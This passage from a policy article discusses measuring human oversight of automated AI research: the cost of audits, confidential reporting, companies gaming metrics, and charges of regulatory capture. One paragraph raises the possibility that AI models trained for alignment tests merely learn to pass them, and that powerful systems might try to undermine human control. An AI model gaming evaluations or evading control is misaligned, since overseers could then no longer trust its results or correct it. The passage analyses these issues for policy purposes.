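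During a wait, the company also has to decide how to use its computing power. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, make 23 recommendations for preparing for such problems. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they explain that "pacing" should begin with thresholds for severe risk. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Some of those resources could go to the review that the laboratory in the example above lacks.

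### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Measuring oversight takes time from some of the same people who do the reviewing. In the invented laboratory, one careful comparison took nearly five weeks of the review team's time. Some other metrics take less work, because a company already knows how many researchers it employs and what it spends on computing, and it has to decide what its agents may do before it lets them work. The state laws also limit which developers must meet their requirements. In the Illinois bill, the framework and the audit apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

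Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because some of the most informative figures are also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate figures on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and on how companies divide their computing power as highly sensitive, since both could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. CSET describes a similar arrangement, with detailed reports for the government and general ones for everyone else.

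Confidential reports leave the public relying on officials to notice a problem and act on it. Strict reporting duties could also lead company lawyers to take more control over what staff can say. Some participants with government experience in CSET's workshop said that companies were willing to share information informally. CSET therefore also suggests informal requests and voluntary partnerships, along with protection for employees who report dangerous but legal practices.

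Companies could also manipulate the figures. A company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated, and one that wanted investors might overstate it. If a rule required a person to approve every change, that person could comply by clicking "approve" without reviewing anything. Several metrics together are harder to manipulate. If approvals stay at 100% while review time per change falls by two thirds and more defects emerge later, the approvals are weaker evidence of careful review than they used to be. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside organisations could collect some of the data, for example by asking researchers at every company the same survey questions.

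Another objection is that auditing has come too early. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own policy may therefore learn very little about risk. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly questions whether evaluators with access to a company's operations will produce useful results.

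This is a strong objection to treating an audit as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one to measuring review. An auditor can determine whether an engineer read a change, and for how long, without a theory of alignment. The findings could show that the company had stopped checking, even if they would not show that the model was safe.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the richest AI companies, are both asking for rules they could easily afford to follow. A new competitor would find it much harder to pay for resident evaluators and annual audits. A compulsory wait could also protect whichever company was ahead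 when the wait began, since a rival with a breakthrough would have to delay building on it.

A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would address part of this concern by sparing small developers the cost of audits. The wait would also mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Chan, Clymer and CSET's workshop had all argued for some form of oversight measurement before Amodei published the plan, so the case for it doesn't depend on trusting those companies.

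Regulatory capture could still happen in the details. Someone has to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, which changes need human review, and who may work as an evaluator. If the largest companies wrote those definitions, they could choose ones that matched what they already did. In METR's check, Anthropic itself decided how much of the evaluator's evidence the public saw. A law could give that decision to a regulator, and the companies' response to such a clause would be a fair test of Sacks's charge.
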